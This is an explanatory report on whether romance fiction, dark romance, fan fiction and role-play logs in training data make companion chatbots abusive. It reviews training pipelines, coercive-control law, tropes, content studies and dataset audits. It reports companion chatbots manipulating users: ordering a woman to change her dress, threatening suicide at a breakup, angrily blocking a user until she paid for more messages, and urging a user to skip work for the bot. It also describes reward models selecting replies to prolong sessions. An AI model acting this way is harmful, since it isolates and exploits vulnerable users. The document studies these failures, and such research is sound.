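# Romance fiction, fan fiction and role-play logs as sources of abusive behavior in companion chatbots

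## How romance fiction could reach a chatbot's behavior

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, converse with a user as a friend or romantic partner. Each runs on a companion model, a language model (software that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word) that a company has trained or instructed to play the part. Some users report that their chatbot partners act jealous, give orders about clothes and friends, or persist after the user refuses something. One proposed cause is that the models learned from romance novels, fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters or worlds, mostly on free archives) and role-play logs (saved exchanges in which two parties, human or chatbot, take turns writing as characters).

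*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. One, a 21-year-old woman, recalled mentioning to her Character.AI companion that she would be wearing a dress to a party. The companion told her not to wear it, saying "It doesn't look good. Change your clothes," and warned that she would attract looks. When she later wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself.

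The reply about the dress could have come from several sources. Another user had based the companion on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The woman did not know the book, and the companion at first seemed to her a gentleman. Whoever built the character may have written possessiveness into it, or the training data may have included that book or many like it. The company may also have trained the model to favor replies that keep people talking. An interview with the woman cannot show which explanation is right.

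### How companies make a companion model

In the first stage, pretraining, a company collects a very large body of text, typically web pages, books and forum posts, and has the model predict each word from the words before it. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives with more text of the same kind. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

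Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of texts. For a companion chatbot, these may be friendly dialogues or role-play logs, from which the model learns its conversational style. Safety training then makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and to answer carefully when, for example, a user mentions suicide. Companies often have people or a second model rate candidate replies, then train the chatbot to favor replies like the highly rated ones.

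The same technique works for any goal that a company can score. CHAI's app lets users build and talk to their own characters. According to the company's published timeline of its models, it introduced its first in-house model in February 2023 because open-source models had not been adapted "for social and engagement purposes." In March it added a reward model, a second model trained on signals from users to score replies. The system drafts four replies and sends the one with the highest score. In May the company used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to lower the probability that a chat session ends.

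The character description and the conversation also shape a chatbot's behavior, but only once someone uses the product. The description, often written by a user, specifies which character the chatbot plays, and the company may add instructions that users never see. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the description and the recent messages, so if the chatbot writes a jealous line and the user answers tenderly, that exchange becomes part of the text the model continues.

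Different companies can carry out different stages of training. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Character.AI said that it had needed to pretrain its own models when it started, but that many more pretrained models had since become available. It would now use other firms' models more and put more of its resources into the training that follows pretraining. A companion chatbot built on another firm's model starts from whatever fiction that firm collected for pretraining.

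### Relationship scripts and coercive control

A relationship script is a learned sequence of what one partner does and how the other should respond. For example, he objects to her dress, she takes this as a sign that he cares, she changes, and he softens. In an abusive script, control, threats, surveillance or ignored refusals are presented as love. The response matters as much as the act, because the heroine's blush or surrender makes an order read as a declaration of love. A model that learns from stories learns both partners' parts, including what a lover in a story tends to do after hearing "no."

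Romance fiction has several patterns of this kind, and three of them resemble what users report. These three also resemble what researchers on domestic abuse call coercive control, a concept that the American sociologist Evan Stark developed. *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* (Tolmie, Smith and Wilson, 2023) summarizes his account, in which an abuser reduces a partner's freedom through a repeated course of conduct. The direct tactics are violence and intimidation, and the indirect ones are isolation, deprivation, exploitation and microregulation, which means rules for the small details of daily life.

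Stories of jealous devotion present a partner's resentment of friends and rivals as proof of love. An extreme example is the yandere, a character type from Japanese popular fiction whose devotion turns obsessive and violent. The Australian law article *CALD Communities as "Collateral Damage" in the Criminalization of Coercive Control* lists jealousy alongside the monitoring of movements and social restriction. The British government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), lists isolating a victim from family and colleagues and criticizing their choice of friends.

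The brooding, possessive partner is moody and dominant, and makes decisions for the person he loves, which the story presents as protection. This matches the guidance almost literally, since its list of controlling behaviors includes dictating what a victim can wear and whom they meet or talk to. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, adds in *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* that the abuser may present such control as being in the victim's best interests and reward good behavior with gifts, both of which will be familiar to romance readers.

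When a story treats persistence as passion, a refusal becomes an obstacle that the lover overcomes to prove his feelings. The statutory guidance lists coercing victims into doing things they are unwilling to do, following them and turning up unexpectedly, and it warns that control often continues or intensifies after a relationship ends. The CPS says a suspect's threats of suicide can be used as evidence to help prove the offense.

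Under English law, coercive control must be repeated or continuous, have a serious effect on the victim, and take place between people with a personal connection. One remark about a dress meets none of these conditions by itself. A chatbot also cannot hit anyone, take their wages or block a door, but it can send messages at any hour that isolate, regulate and threaten. The term is therefore useful for describing what the replies contain, but it leaves open how much power they have over the person who receives them.

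The CPS uses a test from police guidance to tell a harmless grumble from an abusive script. Partners in ordinary relationships sometimes decide things for each other, and somebody compromises, but in an abusive relationship the decisions become rules, and breaking them has consequences. By that standard, a companion that says once that it dislikes a dress has given an opinion, while one that accuses or threatens the user whenever they go out has made a rule.

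### The claim in five links

The claim that romance fiction makes companions abusive is really a chain of claims, and each link needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The fiction contains abusive scripts | Content studies of novels and fan fiction; surveys of what readers choose |
| The training data contains the fiction | Inventories of datasets; company disclosures; tests of whether a model can reproduce passages |
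| Models learn the scripts from it | Experiments that train a model on chosen texts and compare its replies with those of a model without them |
| Companion use brings the scripts out | Character descriptions, chat logs, user reviews, transcripts and controlled tests |
| Users are affected | Surveys and experiments with readers and with chatbot users, preferably over time |

Strong evidence for one link does not establish the next. Many possessive heroes in a training collection do not show that a model will act like one, because the same collection probably holds advice columns and domestic-abuse leaflets that identify the behavior as abuse. A model may also be able to write a jealous lover on request and never do so otherwise. Whether romance fiction causes abusive behavior in a chatbot therefore depends mostly on learning and bringing out, the third and fourth rows of the table. Harm to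 users is a somewhat separate question, because a companion that talks a lonely person out of seeing friends does the same damage whether its lines came from a novel or a product manager.

### Where training data sits among the possible causes

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to set out the possible causes. The team, from computer science, psychology, law, communication and English, collected potentially harmful traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. For four of the traits, they drew a causal map linking possible causes to the trait and the trait to its harms. They count a person as harmed if he or she is worse off than without the companion, or than with a more responsibly designed one.

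They call one of the four traits "high attachment anxiety." Companions with this trait are needy, manipulate users who spend time with others, and turn hostile when a user seems unavailable. They suggest that a better-designed companion would say something like "Enjoy your time with friends!" when a user mentions an evening out.

Knox and colleagues work from a common set of eight causes:

- training data that expresses the trait
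- training toward the wrong objective, such as engagement
- commercial incentives
- short design cycles, which leave little time to test how long relationships develop
- the lack of settled norms for relationships between people and AI
- the digital nature of companions, which makes them constantly available
- design for believability, so that users can suspend disbelief about the companion's feelings
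- design that serves what users want in the moment over what they want on reflection, as when someone hands a cigarette to a person who is trying to quit

They cite all eight causes for attachment anxiety, so the map is a poor guide to which cause matters most. But of the four traits they analyze in detail, attachment anxiety is the only one for which they name training data as a cause.

They argue briefly that jealousy could come from training data, through posts in online forums and dramatic fictional portrayals of relationships. They write that such material "presumably exists plentifully" in the data of current models, but they did not measure it or single out romance. They describe their causal claims as speculative hypotheses for others to test, and they do not test them in the paper.

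They also note that users may choose insecure and controlling characters modeled on fictional ones the users admire. Romance fiction could then shape a companion through its readers' tastes, even if the model picked up no general habit of jealousy from its training. The companion that objected to the dress began as a character in a book and may be an example of this.

### Telling the causes apart

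Several explanations compete with the training-data account:

- A user may have written jealousy into the character description, or picked a character who already had it.
- Developers may have given the companion a clingy persona in instructions that users do not see.
- Training for engagement may have favored replies that make it hard to leave.
- The model may have learned jealousy from real people's posts about their relationships.
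- The user's own messages may have steered the conversation there.

Chen and Hiniker favor the commercial explanation, arguing that companies profit when users stay and that companions are "designed to hold onto their users." One participant's companion would angrily block her after an argument, and she used up her free messages winning him back and had to pay for more. This fits a profit motive well, but the motive is inferred from behavior described in users' accounts and in excerpts they selected. The researchers had no access to any company's training or design decisions.

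Engagement training may also amplify behavior learned from fiction. Suppose that 2 in every 100 replies a model drafts are jealous, and that the reward model always scores those highest. If the system drafts four replies independently and sends the one with the highest score, the share of sent replies that are jealous rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. With eight drafts, the number CHAI adopted in December 2023, it is about 15 percent. If earlier training never leads the model to draft a jealous reply, the share stays at zero however highly the reward model would score one. These percentages are only illustrative. CHAI reports gains in engagement and retention but does not describe the tone of the selected replies.

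The most useful question about any example is whether the behavior was unrequested, meaning that neither the user nor the character description called for it. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It analyzed 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts that Replika users had shared on Reddit, and classified the chatbot's role in harmful exchanges by who started the harmful conduct and how directly the chatbot took part. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika introduced the possessiveness itself, answering yes, "because you want to spend more time with me."

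Zhang and colleagues classed 6.2 percent of roughly 10,300 harmful instances as control and 3.5 percent as manipulation, which includes expressions of jealousy about a user's human relationships. These percentages describe only what people chose to post, so they don't measure how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. Screenshots also seldom show the companion's settings or the earlier conversation, either of which may have led to a reply that looks spontaneous. Some of the users thought that "toxic users" had trained the bot. If a company trains on its customers' chats, that theory is a version of the role-play-log explanation.

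If a chatbot acts jealous without being asked to, its users are less likely to be the cause, but the jealousy could still come from the developers' persona, engagement training, real people's posts or fiction. Running the same model without the company's instructions would test the persona, and comparing copies from before and after engagement training would show what that stage added. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with romance fiction and one without, and give both the same neutral character and the same message about a party. Outsiders can rarely run these tests on a commercial companion because companies usually don't release their instructions, training data or earlier models.

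## What romance novels, dark romance and fan fiction depict

The first step in the argument, that the fiction contains abusive scripts, is the easiest to check because anyone can read the books. *Romancing the Darkness* (Leigh, 2026) defines romance broadly, as fiction with a central love story between two or more characters and "a happy and satisfying ending." The definition doesn't require a jealous or domineering partner. But because the ending is always happy, a reader who meets a frightening hero early in the book already knows that he and the heroine will end up happy together. Readers call this ending the HEA, for "happily ever after," though many also accept "happy for now."

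Dark romance is romance fiction in which the love interest coerces, captures or harms the heroine or hero. In *Happily Ever After?/Happily Ever After!* (2026), the literary scholar Erika Kvistad traces it from eighteenth-century Gothic novels through *Jane Eyre* to twentieth-century Gothic romance paperbacks. She also cites Katie Deane, who writes that the genre consolidated in the 2010s and came partly from horror, erotica and fan fiction. The term "dubcon," short for dubious consent, comes from fan fiction and covers scenes where a character's agreement is unclear or given under pressure.

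### The main types of possessive lover

A trope is a stock character or plot pattern that readers of a genre recognize. The five most relevant here differ in how the plot excuses the lover's behavior.

The alpha hero is the broadest type. He is rich, strong or high-ranking, and he expects people to obey him. Earlier versions include Mr. Rochester in *Jane Eyre* (1847) and the desert chief in E. M. Hull's *The Sheik* (1919), who abducts and rapes an Englishwoman, who then falls in love with him. American romance writers were using the label "alpha" by the early 1990s. In a typical plot, he gives the heroine orders, she talks back, he starts making decisions for her and warns off a rival, and he finally admits he is terrified of losing her. The reward is this admission, which recasts his earlier orders as love and makes her the one person who can soften him.

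The hero of a dark romance would be the villain of a conventional love story. In *Liebesromane voller Tabus* (2026), the Swiss broadcaster SRF lists mafia bosses, gang members and stalkers, and says the hero is usually dominant and overrides the woman's wishes. SRF calls this tension practically a condition of the love story. In *The Dark Reality of Dark Romance*, the student blogger Totten (2025) gives an example of what these men commonly say: "She's mine. I will do anything to have her."

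Mafia romance, whose crime bosses are also popular as chatbot characters, presents captivity as protection. The boss acquires the heroine through her father's debt, a kidnapping or a marriage between crime families. He confines her, kills a man who threatens her and finally lets her use his power. Because the rival families in the story are dangerous, she is safer confined with him than she would be free.

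Fans of Japanese anime, manga and games coined the word "yandere" in the 2000s from the Japanese words for being ill and being lovestruck. A yandere is a character who is sweet at first, then constantly watches the person she loves, removes rivals and threatens to kill that person or herself. The best-known example is Yuno Gasai, a schoolgirl in the manga *Future Diary*, whose magical phone diary records every ten minutes what the boy she loves is doing. Some of these stories end as horror, but others present the obsession as the most complete form of devotion and reward it by having the loved one stay.

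Omegaverse fiction began around 2010 among fans of the American TV series *Supernatural*. Its characters have a second sex, which makes them dominant alphas, ordinary betas, or omegas, who go through periods of involuntary sexual need called heat. An alpha recognizes a mate by scent, growls at competitors, and bonds with the omega through a bite, often for life. The invented biology guarantees that the alpha's possessiveness is sincere and that the two belong together. It also makes refusal hard to interpret, since the omega's body may respond sexually to a partner the omega has rejected aloud. Some writers use the same setting to show partners negotiating consent before a heat begins.

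The domineering chief executive, *badao zongcai* in Chinese, grew out of Taiwanese popular romance and spread through mainland web-novel sites in the 2000s. An accident or a contract marriage brings a poorer heroine into his life. He corners her against a wall, has his staff investigate her, forbids her to see other men and pays her bills. When her relatives or colleagues humiliate her, he ruins them. She wins his love and rises in status in front of everyone who looked down on her.

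### One plot as a script

H. D. Carlton's *Haunting Adeline*, one of the best-known dark romances, shows how the separate acts form a sequence. A writer moves into an inherited house to investigate a murder in her family, and a stranger begins to stalk her. *Dark romance*, an article in the school newspaper Wootton Common Sense, describes him repeatedly breaking into her home and leaving a rose for her to find. He also hunts human traffickers, which gives readers much worse men to compare him with. By the end of the story, which continues in a sequel, the stalker and the writer are a couple.

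| Stage | His part | Her part | How the plot justifies him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Enters her house uninvited | Is frightened and wants him gone | Her fear comes mixed with attraction |
| Pursuit | Keeps coming back | Resists, then begins to respond | His persistence counts as devotion |
| Surveillance | Watches her and follows her movements | Learns that he is always near | Other men want to harm her, so watching her protects her |
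| Rescue | Searches for her after traffickers abduct her | Survives captivity and returns to him | His violence now has targets who deserve it |
| Forgiveness | Stays while she recovers | Accepts him as her partner | The happy ending confirms that he was the right man |

Without the table's last column, the first three rows describe an ordinary stalking case, the kind that the British guidance on coercive control covers. The last two rows change how a reader understands the earlier ones. They also depend on events that the hero did not arrange and a real stalker could not count on, such as the arrival of someone worse.

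The hero often has to earn forgiveness. Kvistad draws on Angela Toscano's account of rape in romance fiction, in which one type of hero wrongly assumes that possessing the heroine's body will give him the love he needs. He then has to recognize her as a person and confess, often in a groveling apology, so that she can choose or refuse him. Kvistad finds this arc in Amelia Wilde's *Beast* trilogy (2021), whose hero, Leo, imprisons a woman named Haley as part of a revenge plot against her family.

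The hero does not always apologize, however. In Sam Mariano's *Descent* (2021), Kvistad's other main example, he keeps a woman captive simply because he wants to. Mariano described him as unrepentant when announcing the book, yet the couple end up happily married with a child.

### What researchers have counted

Close readings like these show that the scripts exist. Researchers have used three main kinds of counts to estimate how common they are.

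*"Double Crap!" Abuse and Harmed Identity in Fifty Shades of Grey* (2013), by Amy Bonomi and colleagues, compares E. L. James's bestseller with a checklist of abuse. The novel pairs Christian, a 28-year-old multimillionaire, with Anastasia, a 22-year-old student. The researchers read it repeatedly and wrote narrative summaries of it. They applied definitions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Business Insider's *The foremost academic expert on 'Fifty Shades of Grey' tells us why the movie is truly horrible*. They concluded that emotional abuse was "present in nearly every interaction" between the two characters and that sexual violence was pervasive. *The problem with Fifty Shades of Grey*, a summary in the student newspaper The Suffolk Journal, lists stalking, intimidation and isolation among the behaviors they identified.

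McDaniel's (2013) dissertation, *Representations of Partner Violence in Young Adult Literature*, used a similar method on Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* novels. It compared the main characters' behavior with published warnings about partner violence and found specific matches.

Both studies support the claim that very popular love stories contain abusive scripts. They are weak evidence about romance in general, since each covers one famous and controversial title or series, and Bonomi's team argued from the start that the relationship was abusive. The two cases are also not independent, because *Fifty Shades* began as *Twilight* fan fiction.

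A second method is to count words across many stories. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) analyzed 1.8 billion words from a random sample of about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a site where mostly amateur writers post fiction. Software extracted 42 million actions with "he" or "she" as the subject and 4.3 million adjectives describing male or female characters. Paid online workers then judged which of the 2,000 most common words fit stereotypes such as "dominant" or "submissive." Three workers rated each word, and at least two had to agree that it fit.

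After adjusting for the larger number of male characters, Fast and colleagues found words for strength about twice as often with men as with women. The differences were smaller for arrogance (1.30 times as often), dominance (1.15) and violence (1.10). Female characters were more often weak (1.73 times as often as male characters), submissive (1.66), afraid (1.46) and dependent (1.43). Men were more often dominant and women more often submissive in all twenty genres. The patterns were nearly identical for male and female authors, with a correlation of 0.98.

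The researchers also used these word counts to predict whether a story's rating was above or below the median, and their model was right 88 percent of the time. Stories with sexual, arrogant or violent men tended to have higher ratings, and those with strong women or domestic men lower ones. This seems to fit a taste for the alpha hero only in part, because stories with frightened, weak or dependent women also tended to have lower ratings. The model had no information about genre, so some of the pattern may reflect which genres readers rate highly.

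The larger problem for identifying abusive scripts is that the software recorded who acted and what they did, but not whom they did it to. It therefore counts a hero who beats a kidnapper the same as a husband who beats his wife. Fast and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level analysis leaves out the wider story, so it cannot detect a script.

The third method relies on labels writers attach to their own stories. Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a free fan fiction archive that hosted over 15 million works by 2025, according to *FicSim* (2025), a paper describing a dataset of long fan fiction. AO3 encourages authors to use four standard warnings, for the death of a major character, sex involving characters under eighteen, rape or other non-consensual sex, and graphic violence. Authors can also decline to say whether any of these apply. They can add any other tags they like, such as "jealousy"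 or "fluff" (light, affectionate content), and volunteers try to standardize the wording.

Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, collected 7,866,512 publicly accessible AO3 works and found the graphic-violence warning on 571,525 of them, or 7.3 percent. The true share of works with graphic violence is probably higher, since writers can opt out of using warnings. They also counted 9.7 million distinct additional tags, so any count of a theme depends on how researchers group different wordings.

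Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, used an existing scheme to sort such tags on 306,111 works into 36 kinds of warning. They compared how many kudos, AO3's version of likes, each work had received from identifiable users. The average was about 150 per work.

| Warning | Works | Share of works | Average kudos compared with works without it |
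|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 174,391 | 57.0% | 34.9 more |
| Violence | 42,084 | 13.7% | no clear difference |
| Sexual abuse | 35,005 | 11.4% | 19.0 more |
| Abuse | 32,111 | 10.5% | 24.0 more |
| Abusive language | 18,708 | 6.1% | no clear difference |
| Kidnapping | 7,561 | 2.5% | not reported |

These are the best available counts of abuse in fan fiction, and they show that abuse is a regular subject with a willing audience. One work can carry several warnings, so the shares cannot be added. Sex scenes may explain some of the extra kudos, because Kovacs and colleagues compared each warning separately and the pornography warning had the largest advantage. They also left out works with fewer than three public kudos, so their sample leans toward stories that found readers.

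A tag also shows only that a subject appears, not how the writer treats it. A story about a woman recovering from a violent marriage and one in which the violent husband is the romantic hero can both carry the "abuse" warning. The 36 categories include none for jealousy, stalking or dubious consent, although these are closer than kidnapping to what chatbot users report. As a measure of abusive scripts, the 10.5 percent figure therefore probably includes stories that condemn abuse and misses stories whose writers didn't tag a jealous or controlling partner as abusive.

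### How much of romance is dark

Sales data show that dark romance is growing, but the industry reports that mention it give no separate total. Connor's *Another Year of Romance, with a Dark Twist* (2025), written for the market-research firm Circana, reported that US print sales of romance were up 24 percent in the year to date. Sales over the previous twelve months had reached 51 million copies, more than double the volume of four years earlier. Connor named Carlton, Rina Kent and Elsie Silver among the fastest-growing authors and linked all three to dark romance, including paranormal and antihero themes. She told a booksellers' conference in February 2026 that dark romance had helped keep adult fiction sales stable in 2025 (Publishers Weekly, *Passion purchases, analog living trend up*, 2026).

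Growth was slower over the full year. Another Publishers Weekly report, *Print book sales rose slightly in 2025*, put US romance at almost 44 million print copies, up 3.9 percent. That total covers a different period from Connor's 51 million and may define the category differently, so the gap does not show a decline. In the first five weeks of 2026, British sales of romance and family sagas fell 11.2 percent by volume from a year earlier, according to The Bookseller's *Ice and spice* (2026). Shops have still made room for dark romance. A photograph published with Glaubitz's news agency report *Dark Romance* (2026) shows a dedicated section in a branch of the bookstore chain Thalia. None of these sales figures include ebooks, the format in which many dark romance authors started.

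Much of the rest of the genre treats consent and equality as part of the fantasy. Kvistad cites Erin Johns Speese, who says Sarah J. Maas's fantasy romances present consensual sex as empowering and essential to a fulfilling sexual life for women. In a study of fan fiction about arranged marriages, Milena Popova found stories that explore how consent can be meaningful between partners with unequal power and that challenge common assumptions about sex within marriage.

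Leigh, who analyzed more than 25 romance novels with trauma themes, describes subgenres built around trauma and recovery. A model trained on those books would be trained on many depictions of abuse, but often as something a character has survived. Romance writers disagree about what the genre should offer. In *From enemies to lovers to "I can change him"*, an article in the student magazine Blot, the British historical saga author Glenda Young said she never lets her heroines fall for a man who undermines them and gets away with it, while the American romance writer Anna Khamsamran defended obsessive and controlling heroes as a safe fantasy.

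Fan fiction writers who label a scene "dubcon" (dubious consent) are producing coercive material, but they are also distinguishing it from scenes in which both partners clearly agree. Many works on AO3 could contain scenes of the second kind, since 57 percent of the works that Kovacs and colleagues examined had a pornography warning and 11.4 percent had one for sexual abuse.

The existing studies don't measure what share of romance novels have a controlling hero, because they either examine books that were already controversial or count words and tags across huge collections. Measuring that share would require a random sample of recent titles, coded by readers who recorded consent and apologies as carefully as threats. Together, the existing studies make it very likely that a large collection of romance and fan fiction contains many abusive scripts and that most of its stories are about something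 else.

### What a training passage keeps

A person who buys a dark romance sees the label as well as the scenes. The word "dark" on the cover is both a warning and an advertisement. Kvistad quotes a slogan from dark romance merchandise, "I use trigger warnings as a check list." She argues that the label is also a cue to read the book as fantasy and not as a picture of how relationships should be. Similarly, the AO3 tag "Dead Dove, Do Not Eat" means that readers should take the other tags literally and that the writer does not endorse what happens.

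Developers usually train language models on this material in pieces. During pretraining, software converts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and cuts it into passages of a fixed maximum length. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on passages of 2,048 tokens, and Meta used 8,192 for most of Llama 3's pretraining. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, which would fill about 64 of GPT-3's passages or 16 of Llama 3's. Developers now often add a later stage of training on much longer passages, some of which could hold an entire novel.

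Cutting a novel into training passages leaves the happy ending in only the last one or two. A model trained on thousands of romances can still learn that they end happily, but when it learns to predict the lines after a refusal in chapter five, the passage does not include the apology in chapter thirty. The cutting therefore separates the hero's act from his remorse. It also separates the act from the rescue that was supposed to justify it, so the remaining text does not always present him more favorably than the full novel does.

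Warnings are even more easily lost. *Descent* has "dark romance" in its full title, but that would appear in the first passage at most, and the author's warnings are on her website, not in the book. AO3 displays its tags above the story, so they are lost if the text-extraction software keeps only the story, and they stay with the opening if it keeps the whole page.

Short fan fiction is more likely than a novel to fit whole in a single passage. In the sets of AO3 stories that Wolska and colleagues assembled to test automatic warnings, the median length was between about 2,100 and 2,500 tokens. More than half of those stories would fit in a passage of 8,192 tokens with their endings included. But the average length was three to four times the median, so a minority of long works contains most of the text, and software has to cut those works.

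The same experiment suggests that a short extract may reveal little about a story. Wolska and colleagues trained one program on the words of entire stories, ignoring their order, and a language model called BERT on at most 512 tokens of each. The simpler program detected the violence warning better in all four tests, though only barely in one. The researchers attribute its advantage to being trained on the whole text. Many passages from a violent story presumably contain no violence, so the share of works with a warning is a poor estimate of the share of training passages that depict abuse.

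When a novel is cut into passages, the characters' inner thoughts are the context most likely to remain, because they are next to the acts they interpret. *Beast*, like most contemporary romance, alternates between the two partners as first-person narrators. During one coercive scene, Haley thinks, "Being afraid isn't the same as hating," and describes a desire she does not want to feel. Leo's narration shows that he is hurting her on purpose, with increasing inner conflict. A passage from Haley's side would keep the suggestion that she secretly wants what she is resisting. It might leave out Leo's doubts, and it would probably leave out his apology several chapters later and the label that marks the scene as fantasy.

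## How much of this writing is in training data

Few companies publish lists of the texts they train on, so most of what researchers know about fiction in training data comes from older or openly shared collections. The best documented is BookCorpus. Yukun Zhu, Ryan Kiros and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it in about 2014 to help software match film subtitles with sentences in the books the films were based on. They downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks.

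### Romance in BookCorpus

Zhu's team reported 11,038 books. Romance was the largest genre, with 2,865 books, or 26 percent. The collection also included 1,479 fantasies and 786 works of science fiction.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the original files and found only 7,185 different books. Zhu's team had kept one folder per genre, and a book with several genre labels was in several folders. 2,930 books appeared more than once, and six appeared five times.

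The 26 percent is therefore a share of files, and romance's share of different books is higher. Bandy and Vincent counted 2,880 files in the romance folder and confirmed that each file name stood for one book. Since a folder cannot hold two files with the same name, those must be 2,880 different books, or 40 percent of the 7,185 different books in the dataset. The share rises because removing duplicates reduces the total but not the number of romance titles.

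Bandy and Vincent compare the share of files with two other figures. Romance made up 18.0 percent of BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 collection made with the same method, and 16.0 percent of the 411,826 books they found listed on Smashwords in 2021. The Smashwords figure probably leaves out erotica, which the site hides by default. They suggest that romance is so common among free ebooks because it sells well for self-published authors.

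Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that developers trained on the version they audited, although its word and sentence counts match the published totals exactly. Ninety-eight files were empty, and several hundred more seemed to be cut short. Bandy and Vincent also looked only briefly at the books' contents. One example they give, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, has the Smashwords tags "alpha male" and "submissive female." They warn that a model trained on many similar books could reproduce harmful gender stereotypes, but they did not count such books.

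BookCorpus was part of the training data for more than thirty well-known language models, including OpenAI's first GPT model, Google's BERT and ALBERT, Facebook's RoBERTa, and XLNet. GPT is the closest of these to a companion model because it continues a text, whereas BERT and its variants mainly fill in missing words and help with tasks such as search.

Google's engineers also saw romance novels as a source of conversational style, long before companion apps became popular. In May 2016, Engadget's *Google's neural network is binge reading romance novels* (2016) reported that the company had been feeding 2,865 of them to a neural network, including *Fatal Desire* and *Jacked Up*. Zhu's team had reported the same number of romances, so the novels almost certainly came from BookCorpus. The work was research, not a finished product. According to CBS News' *Why Google's artificial intelligence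 is devouring romance novels*, Andrew Dai, the engineer in charge, complained that the Google app's responses were "very factual" and hoped the work would help make them more conversational. Android Authority's *After reading thousands of romance books* (2016) quoted one of the network's sentences, "I wanted to kill him," and traced the story to a research paper, *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*.

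### The Pile and GPT-J

BookCorpus has just under a billion words, and developers soon wanted far more. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, built the Pile, a free collection of 825 gibibytes of text (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) from 22 sources. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists three collections of books among those sources. The shares below account for the repetition of some sources during training.

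| Collection | Size | Share of training text | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 101.0 GiB | 12.1% | Fiction and nonfiction from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site |
| Project Gutenberg (PG-19) | 10.9 GiB | 2.2% | Books from before 1919 |
| BookCorpus2 | 6.3 GiB | 0.75% | 17,868 free books from Smashwords |

BookCorpus2 is another name for BookCorpusOpen, so about 18 percent of its books, or more than 3,000, are romances. BookCorpus2 makes up 0.75 percent of the Pile's training text, so if the romances are of average length, they account for about 0.14 percent of that text.

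Books3 could contain much more romance. Judging by its size and average file length, it holds about 197,000 books, but Gao and colleagues give no breakdown by genre. If we assume, just to illustrate the scale, that one book in twenty is a romance, Books3 would add nearly 10,000 romances and bring the total to around 0.7 percent of the training text.

Gao and colleagues also considered including fan fiction, which they called "a significant untapped resource" because training data contained little short fiction. They wrote that people had posted hundreds of gibibytes of it, mostly on FanFiction.net and AO3. They left it out only because other sources were easier to obtain.

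The Pile's creators had already downloaded and processed Literotica, a site for erotic short stories, when they decided against including it. Without fan fiction, Literotica would have been the dataset's only source of short fiction, which they thought would probably bias a model. It also needed more checking than they had given their other sources, and it contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes. Their published reasons do not mention coercion between lovers.

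The Pile may still include individual stories from the amateur fiction sites that Gao and colleagues chose not to download in bulk, because two of its other sources draw on the wider web. About 18 percent of its text comes from a general web crawl between 2013 and 2020, and another 10 percent comes from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists several models trained on the Pile, including GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J. EleutherAI released the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021 for anyone to download and modify, and some hobbyists and small companies fine-tuned it for role-play. GPT-J is one of the few companion-chatbot models whose pretraining sources are public.

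### Fan fiction in web crawls

Developers now take most of their pretraining text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved copies of web pages since 2008. Researchers usually know little about what is in these copies. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. They had a large language model label example pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole sample.

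They also measured the effect of two popular filters that select the "best" pages. FineWeb-Edu favors pages with educational value, and the DCLM filter favors pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Category | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
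| Adult content (topic) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The choice of filter changes the share of creative writing about fourfold, so two companies can start with the same crawl and train on very different amounts of fiction. Even the unfiltered 1.9 percent is a lot of text at current scales. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, it would be 190 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million novels of 100,000 words each.

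No category isolates romance. Creative writing covers every genre, and under the labeling instructions of Wettig and colleagues, a book excerpt about a first date gets the topic "Social Life" rather than "Literature." Each page gets one topic and one format, so the same story can count in two rows of the table.

To filter out sexual material, the pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) rejects pages from blocklisted sites, then pages with certain words in their web addresses. It no longer rejects a whole page for containing a word on a list of obscenities, because removing individual junk lines instead kept more text and produced better models. Rules like these may remove an erotica site, but they cannot detect a stalker hero in a story with an innocent web address and no explicit scenes. The pipeline also rejects pages of more than 100,000 words, which would exclude a long novel posted on one page but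 keep the same novel posted chapter by chapter.

The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs AO3, confirmed in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that Common Crawl had saved AO3 stories. In December 2022 it added code asking Common Crawl not to crawl the site again, but it cannot remove stories from existing copies. *FicSim* used December 2022 as its cutoff and included only stories that writers had started and finished afterward.

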